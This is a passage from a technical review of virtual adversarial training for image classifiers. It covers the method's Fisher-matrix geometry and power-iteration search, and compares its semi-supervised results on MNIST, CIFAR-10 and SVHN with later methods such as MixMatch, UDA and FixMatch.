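Because of this factorisation, the rank of $H$, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, is at most $C - 1$. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the middle matrix, which is the Fisher information of the scores, sends that direction to zero. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (2025) identifies this as the only direction the matrix sends to zero when every class has non-zero probability. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) gives an equivalent argument from the fact that the probabilities sum to one.

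For a ten-class digit classifier, at most 9 of the 784 perpendicular directions around an image change the output to second order. The figures are 9 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 999 of 150,528 for ImageNet. In *Model-centric Data Manifold*, Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) explored the other directions for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. Moving along them added noise to the digits until people could no longer read them, but the network still classified them with high confidence. A low virtual adversarial loss therefore does not mean a network responds to images as people do.

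The small rank also helps explain why a single power iteration can be effective. A random start in 784 dimensions has nearly all its length in directions that do not affect the output, and the first multiplication removes those components, leaving at most nine directions. Miyato and colleagues inferred from the success of $K = 1$ that $\lambda_1$ must be much larger than $\lambda_2$ in their experiments. The rank bound weakens that inference, because one iteration helps a good deal even when the nonzero eigenvalues are similar.

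The same structure allows an exact solution. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) replaces the full matrix with a $C \times C$ matrix, from which a standard routine can recover the dominant direction. Zhang and colleagues do the same. But building the small matrix requires one input gradient per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for ImageNet.

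*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) attacks trained networks by running power iteration on the Fisher matrix, and class gradients also take the most computation in this method. On ImageNet, the search took about 48 seconds with all the classes, and about 3 seconds with a random sample about a fifth as large, drawn at each iteration. The finite difference in VAT avoids the problem because it needs one backpropagation per iteration however many classes there are.

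### Two classes, and a missing sign

With two classes the rank is at most one, and the matrix simplifies to

$$H = p_1(1-p_1)\, g g^\top,$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two score gradients. Multiplying any $v$ by this matrix produces a multiple of $g$. One power iteration therefore finds the dominant eigenvector exactly, up to its sign, which depends on which side of the boundary's direction the random start happened to point.

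The logistic model with weights $(3, 4)$ and score 1 shows how the sign of the perturbation affects the divergence. The only non-zero eigenvalue of the divergence's Hessian is $p_1(1-p_1)\|w\|_2^2 = 0.1966 \times 25 = 4.92$, so the approximate penalty at radius 0.1 is $\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 4.92 = 0.0246$. The candidate perturbation $(-0.06, -0.08)$ lowers the score to 0.5 and has an exact divergence of 0.0263, while $(0.06, 0.08)$ raises the score to 1.5 and has an exact divergence of 0.0226. The true worst case therefore points towards the decision boundary. The approximation gives the same value for both perturbations, and that value lies between the two exact divergences.

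The first perturbation is also the L2 step that adversarial training would choose if the true class were 1. If the true class were 0, adversarial training would step in the opposite direction, while the virtual worst case would not change. The two methods therefore perturb the input in the same direction when the prediction is correct and in opposite directions when it is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity in sign by reversing the perturbation whenever it failed to raise the loss on the label. VAT has no label, so it cannot use this check, and its algorithm includes no other. Comparing the divergence at $x + r$ and $x - r$ would take one more forward pass. At radius 0.1 this would gain little, since the wrong sign reduces the penalty by only 14%.

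### The largest eigenvalue against the sum

Random perturbation training uses the same divergence with $r$ drawn evenly from the sphere of radius $\epsilon$. In $d$ dimensions and at small radii, its average penalty and VAT's penalty are

$$\text{random: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2d}\sum_i\lambda_i, \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\lambda_1.$$

The worst case is largest relative to the average, by a factor of $d$, when all the sensitivity lies in one direction. Since at most $C - 1$ eigenvalues are non-zero, their sum is at most $(C-1)\lambda_1$, so the worst case is at least $d/(C-1)$ times the average. This minimum ratio is 87 for MNIST, 341 for CIFAR-10 and 151 for ImageNet, for any softmax classifier whose output is not completely flat at $x$.

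A larger $\alpha$ could make up for that factor, but it would not make the two penalties equivalent. Suppose one network has eigenvalues 4 and 1 at some input and another has 2.5 and 2.5. The random-noise penalty is the same for both, because the sums are equal, but the VAT penalty is 60% larger for the first. Training with VAT reduces the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction until another direction overtakes it, so it tends to even out the sensitivities. With random noise, the same reduction in any direction lowers the penalty equally.

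Miyato and colleagues expected the emphasis on the largest eigenvalue to help as long as the true output distribution is equally smooth in all directions around the input. This condition can fail near a real border between classes, where the correct answer should change quickly in one direction and hardly at all in the others. VAT then flattens the classifier's output along the direction in which a good classifier is most sensitive.

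VAT's weight gradients also vary less from one random draw to the next than those of random perturbation training, because power iteration turns different random starts towards the same line. During training on MNIST, the spread of the gradient relative to its average was up to three times as large for random perturbations as for VAT. To test whether this explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients of nine random perturbations at every update and chose the best $\alpha$ for them. The relative spread was then no larger than VAT's at the start of training, but random perturbation training still did worse. This supports their view that taking the maximum matters in itself, at least on MNIST, the only dataset on which they report the comparison.

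### A penalty that ignores how the weights are written

Unlike weight decay, both penalties act on the network's outputs. Two sets of weights that produce the same outputs for every input have the same virtual adversarial loss. In 2015 Miyato and colleagues called this invariance to reparametrisation and counted it among the method's main advantages.

Their example is linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where the virtual adversarial loss is exactly $\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This has the same form as L2 weight decay when the model's parameters are the coefficients themselves. If each coefficient is instead the cube of a parameter, coefficients of 1 and 8 come from parameters of 1 and 2. Weight decay on those parameters penalizes them in the ratio 1 to 4, while the virtual adversarial loss still penalizes the coefficients in the ratio 1 to 64, because the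 function has not changed.

Deep networks have this kind of redundancy throughout. Rectified linear units pass positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In a network built from them, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights does not change any output. Unlike weight decay, VAT penalizes both versions of the network equally.

The invariance applies only to which function minimises the objective, and gradient descent may still take different paths to that function under different parametrisations. It also does not extend to the inputs, because the radius is a length in input units. Rescaling pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range 0 to 255 requires a radius 255 times as large. Rescaling only one colour channel changes which perturbation is the worst.

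### Larger radii and close eigenvalues

At small radii the penalty is $\tfrac12\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, averaged over the inputs. Only the product $\alpha\epsilon^2$ matters, so doubling the radius has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by four. Miyato and colleagues used this to justify fixing $\alpha = 1$ and tuning only $\epsilon$. At larger radii, $\alpha$ still only scales the penalty, while $\epsilon$ determines how far from each input the network must remain consistent.

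The logistic model shows how the approximation deteriorates as the radius grows.

| Radius | Approximation | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0246 | 0.0263 | 0.0226 |
| 0.5 | 0.614 | 0.716 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 9.83 | 6.00 | 2.38 |

The error is worse when the network is confident. If the weights and score are ten times larger, at $(30, 40)$ and 10, the boundary stays at distance 0.2, but the probability of class 1 at the input is 0.99995. At radius 0.3 the approximate divergence is only 0.005, because $p_1(1-p_1)$ is almost zero. The exact divergence is 5.0 towards the boundary, where the perturbation flips the answer, and 0.0006 away from it. The missing sign check now matters a great deal, because about half of all random starts lead to the harmless direction, away from the boundary.

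VAT uses the quadratic approximation only to choose a direction. The fifth step of the algorithm computes the true divergence at $x + r$, so an error in the search can make the penalty smaller than the true maximum but never larger. In the logistic model, the direction is correct up to sign at every radius because the score is linear. A deep network is nonlinear, so the direction of greatest curvature at $x$ need not be the direction of greatest change at distance $\epsilon$. Terjék called the approximation "crude and cheap" and noted that the ratio of output change to input change rarely stays constant as the radius grows. Projected gradient descent avoids relying on the curvature at a single point by taking several steps and recomputing the gradient at each one.

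Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the quadratic formula on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of at most 8/255 per pixel. The error for a ResNet-18 network was 0.00068, which they concluded can be ignored in practice. They compared it with the largest eigenvalue (0.77) and not with the divergence, so one cannot tell from these figures what share of the divergence the formula misses. VAT also often uses much larger perturbations. Miyato and colleagues described CIFAR-10 images perturbed at the best-performing radius as "on the verge of total corruption". The small-radius theory explains the search for a perturbation better than it explains the penalty at such a distance.

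Power iteration also converges slowly when the top eigenvalues are close together, but at small radii this barely weakens the perturbation it finds. If the diagonal entries in the earlier example are 4 and 3.9, one iteration from $(0.6, 0.8)$ leaves $v$ pointing mostly along the weaker eigenvector, yet $v^\top Hv$ is already 3.94 out of a possible 4. The direction it finds will, however, vary from one random start to the next.

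Power iteration is less accurate when there are many moderate eigenvalues. Suppose a ten-class network has one eigenvalue of 4 and eight of 2, and the random start has equal components along all nine eigenvectors. Then $v^\top Hv$ reaches 2.67 after one iteration, 3.33 after two and 3.94 after four, so one iteration recovers only two thirds of the worst case.

The middle factor of $H$ indicates when to expect several eigenvalues close to the largest. If the network splits nearly all the probability between two classes, that factor has nearly rank one, and a single iteration is almost exact. If all $C$ classes are equally likely, the factor's $C-1$ non-zero eigenvalues are equal, and only differences among the score gradients can separate the eigenvalues of $H$. A network that assigns similar probabilities to many classes, such as one early in training, is therefore the most likely to need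 more iterations. Miyato and colleagues warned that the largest eigenvalue may not always be much larger than the rest, and that one iteration might not be enough for some datasets and models.

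## The first semi-supervised results, 2015 to 2017

Miyato and colleagues first tried VAT in 2015 on two artificial problems prone to overfitting. The two classes formed interlocking half-moons in one problem and concentric circles in the other. These curves lay in a plane, which a linear map placed in a space with many more dimensions. The final version of the paper used 16 labelled points in 100 dimensions. An earlier version used 20 labelled points in 500 dimensions, plus another 100 for choosing the radius, and averaged the test error over 50 repetitions.

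In the 500-dimensional version, a network with one hidden layer soon reached zero training error without any penalty, but its boundary did not follow the curves. Weight decay, dropout and random perturbation training did not correct the boundary, but adversarial training and VAT did. On the half-moons, the average virtual adversarial loss was 0.17 after either of these two methods and 1.30 without a penalty. Random perturbation training left the network even less smooth than training without a penalty. In 500 dimensions, a random perturbation needs to be only about 22 times as long as the worst one to have the same effect, and the search included radii up to 100 times the shortest, so a short radius does not explain this result.

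Every training point in these problems had a label, so the problems tested VAT as protection against overfitting, not as a way to use unlabelled data. They were also a weak test of the search for the worst direction. With two classes, a single power iteration already finds the dominant eigenvector exactly, up to its sign, so one iteration did as well as four, which surprised Miyato and colleagues.

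### Digits with 100 labels

The first real semi-supervised test trained networks on 100 labelled MNIST digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones. The networks had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. In the final version of the 2015 paper, VAT had a test error of 2.33%, compared with 21.98% for a plain network. The earlier version gave 2.12% for VAT, which some later comparisons quote. With 1,000 labels, VAT had an error of 24.63% on SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers, and 9.88% on NORB, a set of photographs of toy figures.

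*Semi-supervised Learning with Ladder Networks*, by Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, reported a lower error than VAT on the digits, 1.06% with 100 labels. A ladder network adds random noise to its input and to every hidden layer, and trains a second network, the decoder, to recover the clean signals from the noisy ones. The best method of the time therefore used only random perturbations. It also required the network to reconstruct each layer in detail, in addition to keeping its output stable.

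In 2017 Miyato and colleagues lowered VAT's error with 100 labels to 1.36%. They kept the same penalty but used four hidden layers instead of two, and they added Gaussian noise to the hidden units during training because it made semi-supervised training more stable. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the random noise.

Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow (2017) independently compared VAT with the ladder network in *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, using similar networks for both. With 100 labels, VAT had an error of 2.14% and the ladder network 1.45%. With 50, the errors were 5.38% and 1.86%, and VAT's result varied much more from run to run. This was not an exact replication, because their version of VAT limited perturbations by the L-infinity norm and they tuned it only roughly. But the results confirmed that VAT could learn from very few labelled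 digits, and that the ladder network did so more reliably.

They also measured the virtual adversarial loss of the trained networks at a radius of 5. VAT's was the lowest, as expected, since VAT minimises this loss. By this measure the ladder network was much smoother than a network trained on labels alone, although its training never penalised the loss. VAT still made more mistakes than the ladder network, so at this level smoothness around the inputs was not what limited accuracy.

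All these figures depend on more labels than the 100 used for training. Miyato and colleagues chose the radius using 1,000 labelled validation digits. Rasmus and colleagues used 10,000, and conceded that nobody with only 100 labels could do this. The extra labels hardly matter for VAT itself on MNIST, because training on 1,000 labels instead of 100 reduced its error only from 1.36% to 1.27%. They matter more when comparing VAT with random perturbation training, whose error fell from 6.81% to 1.58% with the same increase. Anyone with 1,100 labelled digits would train on most of them, and would then gain little from searching for the worst perturbation instead of using a random one.

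### Small photographs

The main experiments of 2017 used CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and SVHN with 1,000. Miyato and colleagues took two convolutional networks, which they call small and large, from recent papers on rival methods. VAT's error on SVHN with 1,000 labels fell from 24.63% in 2015 to 6.83% on the small network, but the change of network alone makes the two results hard to compare.

They ran the large network with and without augmentation, which consisted of randomly shifting each training image by up to two pixels and, for CIFAR-10, sometimes flipping it left to right. The closest rival was Laine and Aila's Π model, a form of consistency training. It passes each image through the network twice under different random disturbances and penalises any difference between the two outputs. Its network was almost the same as the large one.

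| Method, on the large network | Augmentation | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Π model | No | 16.55% | 5.43% |
| VAT | No | 14.18% | 5.77% |
| VAT with entropy term | No | 13.15% | 4.28% |
| Π model | Yes | 12.36% | 4.82% |
| VAT | Yes | 11.36% | 5.42% |
| VAT with entropy term | Yes | 10.55% | 3.86% |

On CIFAR-10, VAT had a lower error than the Π model with or without augmentation. On SVHN it had a slightly higher error in both cases, until Miyato and colleagues added a second penalty, the entropy term.

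They concluded that VAT and augmentation have largely separate benefits and are worth combining. On CIFAR-10, augmentation lowered VAT's error by 2.8 percentage points, but it lowered the Π model's by 4.2, so VAT's lead shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0. A method by Sajjadi and colleagues that also rotated, stretched and sheared the images reached an error of 11.29%, about the same as VAT with only shifts and flips. VAT's advantage over its rivals was largest when no transformations known to preserve the label were available.

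Miyato and colleagues copied the figures for competing methods from the original papers. The comparison with the Π model is fairly sound because the networks match, though training schedules and tuning may have differed. The ladder network's figure of 20.40% on CIFAR-10 is less informative because it comes from a reduced version with a denoising cost only on the top layer. On MNIST with 100 labels, that version had an error of 3.06%, almost three times that of the full ladder network. Rasmus and colleagues did not run the full version on CIFAR-10.

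The 2017 tables also lack a result for a network trained on the 4,000 labels alone. The closest substitute is the 23.33% error that Rasmus and colleagues obtained with a similar large network, which they had regularised with some care. VAT made about two fifths fewer errors than that. Miyato and colleagues relied less on extra labels to choose the radius here than on MNIST, because they took the 1,000 validation images for CIFAR-10 from the 4,000 labelled ones. For SVHN they used 1,000 validation labels in addition to the 1,000 for training.

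### The entropy term

The extra penalty is the average entropy of the network's output,

$$-\operatorname*{average}_{\text{all } x}\;\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x).$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the network assigns probability 1 to a single class. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for an output of (0.5, 0.5), 0.33 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.06 for (0.99, 0.01). Minimising it pushes the network towards confident predictions on every image, labelled or not. Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation for semi-supervised learning in 2004.

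Each penalty discourages trivial ways of minimising the other. A network that predicts a uniform distribution everywhere has no virtual adversarial loss, but it has maximum entropy. A network can reduce its entropy by becoming confident on both sides of a boundary that runs through a dense region, but then a small step across the boundary changes the output drastically, which VAT penalises heavily. To keep both penalties low, the network has to be confident near the data and place its decision boundaries where data is sparse, in line with the cluster assumption.

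The entropy term reduced the error on CIFAR-10 by about 7%, from 14.18% to 13.15% without augmentation and from 11.36% to 10.55% with it. On SVHN it reduced the error by more than a quarter. Miyato and colleagues' lead on SVHN depends entirely on this term, which was not part of VAT. They did not report results for the term without VAT or added to the Π model, so their experiments don't show how much of that lead a rival could have gained by adding it.

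If the network initially misclassifies an unlabelled image, VAT tends to stabilise the mistake, and the entropy term makes the network more certain of it. The gains in accuracy imply that training reinforced correct predictions more often than mistakes on these datasets, where the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same collection.

### Random directions as a control

Like VAT, random perturbation training penalises a model for changing its output when the input is perturbed, but it picks the direction of the perturbation at random instead of searching for the worst one. The difference between the two methods' results therefore measures the effect of the search.

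| Task | No penalty | Random direction | Worst direction (VAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | not reported | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |

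Perturbing in the worst direction gave the lower error in every row. For CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels on the small network, the 3.7-point gap is more than ten times the variation between runs. For MNIST with 1,000 labels, the 0.3-point gap is smaller than that variation, so the advantage there is uncertain.

The first two rows have a baseline from the same experiment, which allows a rough estimate of how much the search for the worst-case direction contributed. Random directions achieved 57% of VAT's improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10, so about half of the benefit came from training for consistency alone and the rest from the search. The search mattered far more with 100 labelled digits, where it reduced the error to a fifth of what random directions achieved.

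On the fully labelled digits, VAT also did slightly better than adversarial training, which had an error of 0.71% with L2 steps and 0.79% with L-infinity steps. Adversarial training used the true labels to choose its perturbations, so choosing them without labels did not make VAT less accurate there.

The comparison with random directions was fair on the fully labelled digits, where Miyato and colleagues tried radii up to 50 for random directions and only up to 5 for VAT. For semi-supervised MNIST they give a single range, from 0.05 to 10. If that range also applied to random directions, it may have been too narrow, since a random direction in 784 dimensions can need 28 times the length of the worst one to have the same effect. The figure of 6.81% might then overstate how much searching for the worst direction helps. On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, where training also included random shifts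 and flips, VAT's error was still half a percentage point lower than that of random directions. Miyato and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the large network with few labels, so their results don't show how much the search adds to augmentation there.

Miyato and colleagues ran the test with nine averaged random directions on MNIST, using all the labels and a radius of 2.0 for both methods. They gave the random version its best penalty weight, $\alpha = 7$, and left VAT's at 1. The random version still had a higher test error, so noisier gradients do not explain the whole gap. Virtual adversarial perturbations also disturbed its network more easily than VAT's.

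The fixed radius weakens that conclusion somewhat, because 2.0 was the best value for VAT, and random perturbations usually need to be longer. At small radii, raising $\alpha$ to 7 is equivalent to raising the radius to only about 5.3. The main experiments had tried much longer random perturbations, but only one at a time, and nobody tried nine long ones together.

### One iteration was enough, with ten classes

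Miyato and colleagues tested the accuracy of the search by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment on the large network with more power iterations. The error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, and each figure varied by 0.16 to 0.38 points between runs. The smoothness of the trained networks changed markedly between no iterations and one, then levelled off.

Their caution about other datasets and models is somewhat justified, because none of the 2015 and 2017 experiments involved more than ten classes. With a thousand classes, the search might have to distinguish many more directions. The test also measured the effect on accuracy, not the quality of the perturbation. A better search might find larger changes in the output without improving the classifier, especially if $\epsilon$ was already tuned for a single iteration.

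### Images close to unrecognisable

To choose the radius, Miyato and colleagues compared validation accuracy over a range of values and looked at the perturbed images. At small radii, people could hardly tell a perturbed image from the original, but the penalty improved accuracy less. At the best radius for CIFAR-10, the objects were barely recognisable. At larger radii, accuracy fell, which they attributed to smoothing the output over images that do not resemble anything real.

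Miyato and colleagues also measured the radius on CIFAR-10 after whitening the images, so it does not directly give the change in pixel values. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the data vary equally in all directions. Photographs vary much more in broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail, so a perturbation of fixed length in the whitened space can change the broad patterns by a large amount but the fine detail only slightly.

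The smoothness penalty that worked best on CIFAR-10 compared each image with a point far outside its immediate neighbourhood, so calling the smoothness "local" is misleading. In 2016, Abbas and colleagues had made a similar distinction between small random noise, which constrains a network's local, nearly linear behaviour, and larger noise, which constrains more of its global behaviour. VAT at a large radius seems to act like the larger noise, keeping the decision boundary well away from the data in the directions where the network is most sensitive.

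The large radius also weakens the usual justification for the penalty, which is that the network should give the same answer when a change is too small to see. When the change nearly destroys the image, a person might well give a different answer or none. The only reason to train the network to keep its answer in that case is that doing so improved accuracy on clean images, and a radius chosen for that purpose may not be suitable for resisting an adversary.

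### A robustness check with the method's own perturbations

The 2017 paper included a test of robustness. Miyato and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with VAT and one without, computed virtual adversarial perturbations for each, and gave all the perturbed images to both networks. At a perturbation size of about 0.1, people could not see the changes. At about 1, the images were damaged but still just recognisable, and the network trained with VAT made far fewer mistakes than the other, even on the perturbations computed for it.

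At larger perturbation sizes the order reversed, and the network trained without VAT kept its original answer more often than the VAT-trained one. Miyato and colleagues regarded changing the answer as the more natural behaviour, since the images no longer showed anything identifiable. That is reasonable, but it means they counted stability as a success or a fault depending on whether people could still recognise the images.

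A more serious limitation of the test is that the perturbations came from the same search that VAT uses in training. That search is designed to change the output distribution, not to cause a mistake. It relies on the curvature at the clean image and may step away from the decision boundary instead of towards it. An attacker who knows the label would follow the gradient of the loss, and could take many steps. Low error under VAT's own perturbations shows that training worked as designed, but gives no upper limit on the error that a better search could cause.

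Shinoda and colleagues used a different attack on their MNIST networks, a single step along the gradient of the loss, which is a weak test. With 100 labels and an L-infinity limit, error rose to 16% for VAT and 58% for the ladder network. Under an L2 limit the ladder network did better, with an error of 1.6% compared with 3% for VAT. With 50 labels, VAT did better under L2 and L1 limits as well. Its errors were about 10%, compared with 26% or more for the ladder network, though they varied widely between runs.

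## How the semi-supervised claim held up, 2018 to 2026

Miyato and colleagues had taken the scores for competing methods from other papers, and they had no score for their own network trained on the labelled images alone. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*. They reimplemented VAT and its main competitors on the same network, a Wide ResNet, and ran 1,000 automatic tuning trials for each method and for a baseline trained only on the labelled images.

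The competing methods included the Π model, Mean Teacher and pseudo-labelling. Mean Teacher compares the network's output with that of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's. Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions for unlabelled images, as if they were labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
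| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy term | 13.13% | 5.35% |

VAT beat the other methods on CIFAR-10 and matched Mean Teacher on SVHN. Oliver and colleagues trained every method on images with small random shifts, adding flips and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, so VAT's lead there did not come from a lack of augmentation in the other methods. On SVHN, VAT's error stayed nearly constant as they removed labels, while the Π model's error grew.

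Using unlabelled images helped less than earlier papers had suggested. Laine and Aila had reported that the Π model cut the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%. Against the well-tuned baseline, it cut the error only from 20.26% to 16.37%. Oliver and colleagues also trained a larger, heavily regularised network on the 4,000 labels alone and reached 13.4%, about the same as VAT on the smaller network. The comparison is not like for like, but it suggests that the choice of network can matter as much as the unlabelled images.

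Adding the entropy term to VAT reduced errors on SVHN by 5%, whereas Miyato and colleagues had found a reduction of more than a quarter in 2017. On an artificial problem with two half-moons, the entropy term failed without VAT. The network became confident everywhere, but its decision boundary wound around individual points instead of following the gap between the moons.

### Mismatched classes and small validation sets

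In these benchmarks, the unlabelled images belong to the same classes as the labelled ones because researchers make them by discarding labels from a finished dataset. Someone who collects unlabelled images from elsewhere can't be sure of this. Oliver and colleagues trained a classifier for the six animal classes of CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class, and took the unlabelled images from four classes, some of which were not animals. When too few of those four classes were among the six labelled ones, adding the unlabelled images could make the classifier worse than using none. They did not retune the methods for this test, and doing so might have reduced the harm.

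VAT does not protect against this problem. A photograph of a truck belongs to none of the six animal classes, but the penalty still pushes the decision boundary away from it. The boundary then follows gaps between trucks and animals, which are little help in separating cats from dogs.

Another difficulty is that, as with the digits, methods are tuned on unrealistically large validation sets. The standard SVHN set-up has 1,000 labels for training and 7,325 for validation. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating an error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes nearly 20,000 labelled images. The methods in the table often differ by about one point or less. With a validation set a tenth the size of the training set, Oliver and colleagues could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when comparing them on the same images.

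VAT's radius also needs tuning for each dataset. The best value was 6 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on SVHN, a difference that Oliver and colleagues attributed to how they had rescaled the images.

### Augmentation overtakes added noise

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, kept the form of VAT's penalty but replaced the perturbation. Their method, UDA, computes the network's output for an unlabelled image, holds that output fixed as VAT does, and trains the network to give the same output for a heavily altered copy. For photographs, RandAugment picks the alterations at random from a library of standard image operations. For text, UDA paraphrases a passage by translating it from English into French and back. UDA also ignores images on which the network is unsure and sharpens the remaining targets towards their most likely class.

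With 250 labels, UDA had an error of 5.43% on CIFAR-10 and 2.72% on SVHN. *MixMatch* (2019) reports an error of 36.03% for VAT with 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the lowest among the older methods it tested. The paper's baselines are fairly strong because it used the same Wide ResNet as Oliver and colleagues and retuned each method.

MixMatch itself reached an error of 11.08%. It averages the network's predictions over two augmented copies of an unlabelled image and sharpens the average into a guessed label. It then blends pairs of images, and their labels, in random proportions. With 4,000 labels its error was 6.24%, compared with 10.36% for Mean Teacher, the best of the older methods at that number of labels. The same network trained with all 50,000 labels had an error of 4.17%.

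MixMatch's lead depends on blending and sharpening, not only on augmentation. In a separate set of runs with 250 labels, removing the blending raised its error from 11.80% to 39.11%, slightly worse than VAT, and removing the sharpening raised it to 27.83%. UDA also combines several ingredients, so the gap between its score and VAT's overstates what augmentation contributed.

VAT also lost its lead in learning from private labels. In that setting, networks trained on private data vote on the labels of some public images, and a student network learns from those labels. Each label leaks a little information about the private data, so a method that needs fewer labels protects privacy better. VAT had held the best result on SVHN, with 91.6% accuracy at a privacy loss of 4.96 (lower is better). MixMatch reached 95.2% accuracy at a privacy loss of 0.97.

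*FixMatch* (2020) simplified the method. The network predicts a class for a lightly altered image, and if it is confident enough, that class becomes the training label for a heavily altered copy. *DoubleMatch* (2022) describes the heavy alterations as crucial to FixMatch's gain over many earlier methods. In 2026, researchers were still working on how to set the confidence threshold, as in *MTSSL*.

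### Why a ball is a poor neighbourhood

Suzuki and Sato (2020) argued in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* that VAT smooths a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each image without accounting for the shape of the data. If two images of the same class are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, their regions do not meet, and nothing guarantees that they get the same label. If $\epsilon$ is large enough for the regions to meet, they may also reach into another class.

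Distance in pixel space is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. In an extreme case, a CIFAR-10-sized image has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, and shifting it sideways by one pixel flips all 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A person would still call it the same picture, but the L2 distance is about 55, the largest possible, so a ball around the original that contained the shifted image would contain every other image too. Most directions inside any ball are speckle patterns that no camera produces, and consistent predictions along them do little to connect one real photograph to another.

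Xie and colleagues made the connection precise with a graph. Each possible input is a point, and a line joins two points if an alteration can turn one into the other. If alterations never change the class, a label can spread safely through every group of connected points, and one labelled example per group is enough. Let $P_i$ be the probability that an example falls into group $i$. With $m$ random labelled examples, the chance that a new input falls into a group with no label is

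$$\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)^m.$$

With 50 labels and ten equally likely groups, this is $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%. If the alterations are too limited and each group breaks into ten pieces, it rises to $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. More varied alterations reduce the number of groups, and so the number of labels needed. The argument assumes that every alteration is reversible, yields a plausible input and keeps the class. It also assumes perfect training, so it explains why variety helps but does not predict an error rate.

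### Searching among transformations

Augmentation and worst-case search are compatible. Suzuki and Sato replaced the added perturbation with a transformation $f_\phi$, such as a rotation whose angle is $\phi$, and looked for the setting that changes the output most:

$$\max_{\|\phi\|\le\epsilon} D\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|f_\phi(x))\big).$$

VAT is the special case where $f_\phi(x) = x+\phi$. If the transformation is differentiable in $\phi$ and some value of $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, the same power iteration works on $\phi$ instead of the pixels. Suzuki and Sato used one iteration, as in VAT.

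They followed the set-up of Oliver and colleagues and combined worst-case noise with one kind of transformation at a time. All the results below include the entropy term.

| Added to VAT's worst-case noise | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| Affine map (shift, rotate, scale, shear) | 11.70% | 3.10% |
| Smooth warp with 16 control points | 13.06% | 4.12% |
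| A separate shift for every pixel | 14.27% | 4.93% |
| A multiplier for each colour channel | 14.33% | 5.19% |

Of the three ways of moving pixels, those that gave the search more freedom produced higher error. An affine map has only six parameters and keeps straight lines straight, while shifting each pixel separately can break up an object's shape. On CIFAR-10, separate shifts produced a higher error than no transformation. This supports the explanation that VAT is weak because of the set of perturbations it searches.

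Searching for the worst case still helped. Random affine maps with random noise gave errors of 12.71% on CIFAR-10 and 6.06% on SVHN, compared with 11.70% and 3.10% for the worst-case versions. But Suzuki and Sato used the radii they had chosen for the worst-case search in both versions, so stronger random transformations might have closed part of the gap. Random transformations did somewhat better than VAT on CIFAR-10, although their results varied more between runs, and did worse than VAT on SVHN.

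Increasing the radius gradually from zero during training lowered the errors further, to 11.26% and 2.86%. It also helped plain VAT, whose error on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 10 fell to 13.26%, from 14.31% with a constant radius. Some of the harm from a large radius may therefore come from imposing it too early.

With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, worst-case transformations had an error of 36.3%, compared with 50.2% for the best of the older methods that Suzuki and Sato ran, which included VAT. But *MixMatch* gives 36.0% for ordinary VAT on the same network with the same number of labels. Its version was freshly tuned and tested with a running average of the network's weights, which Suzuki and Sato acknowledged as an advantage. Those details, together with the choice of labelled images, apparently reduced the error as much as the transformations did, so comparisons of VAT across papers are unreliable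 when labels are this scarce.

*Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) divides the perturbation by direction. If images lie on a thin curved sheet in pixel space, tangent directions run along the sheet and normal directions leave it. Smoothness along the sheet lets labels spread between real images, while smoothness across it protects against noise. Ordinary VAT perturbs only in the single most sensitive direction, which may be almost entirely normal, as in the tilted-boundary example. Penalizing each part separately ensures that both are trained. The drawback is that the method needs an estimate of the sheet. A generative model can supply one, because small changes to its internal code move its output in tangent directions, but any error in the model misdirects the perturbation.

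### What consistency can guarantee
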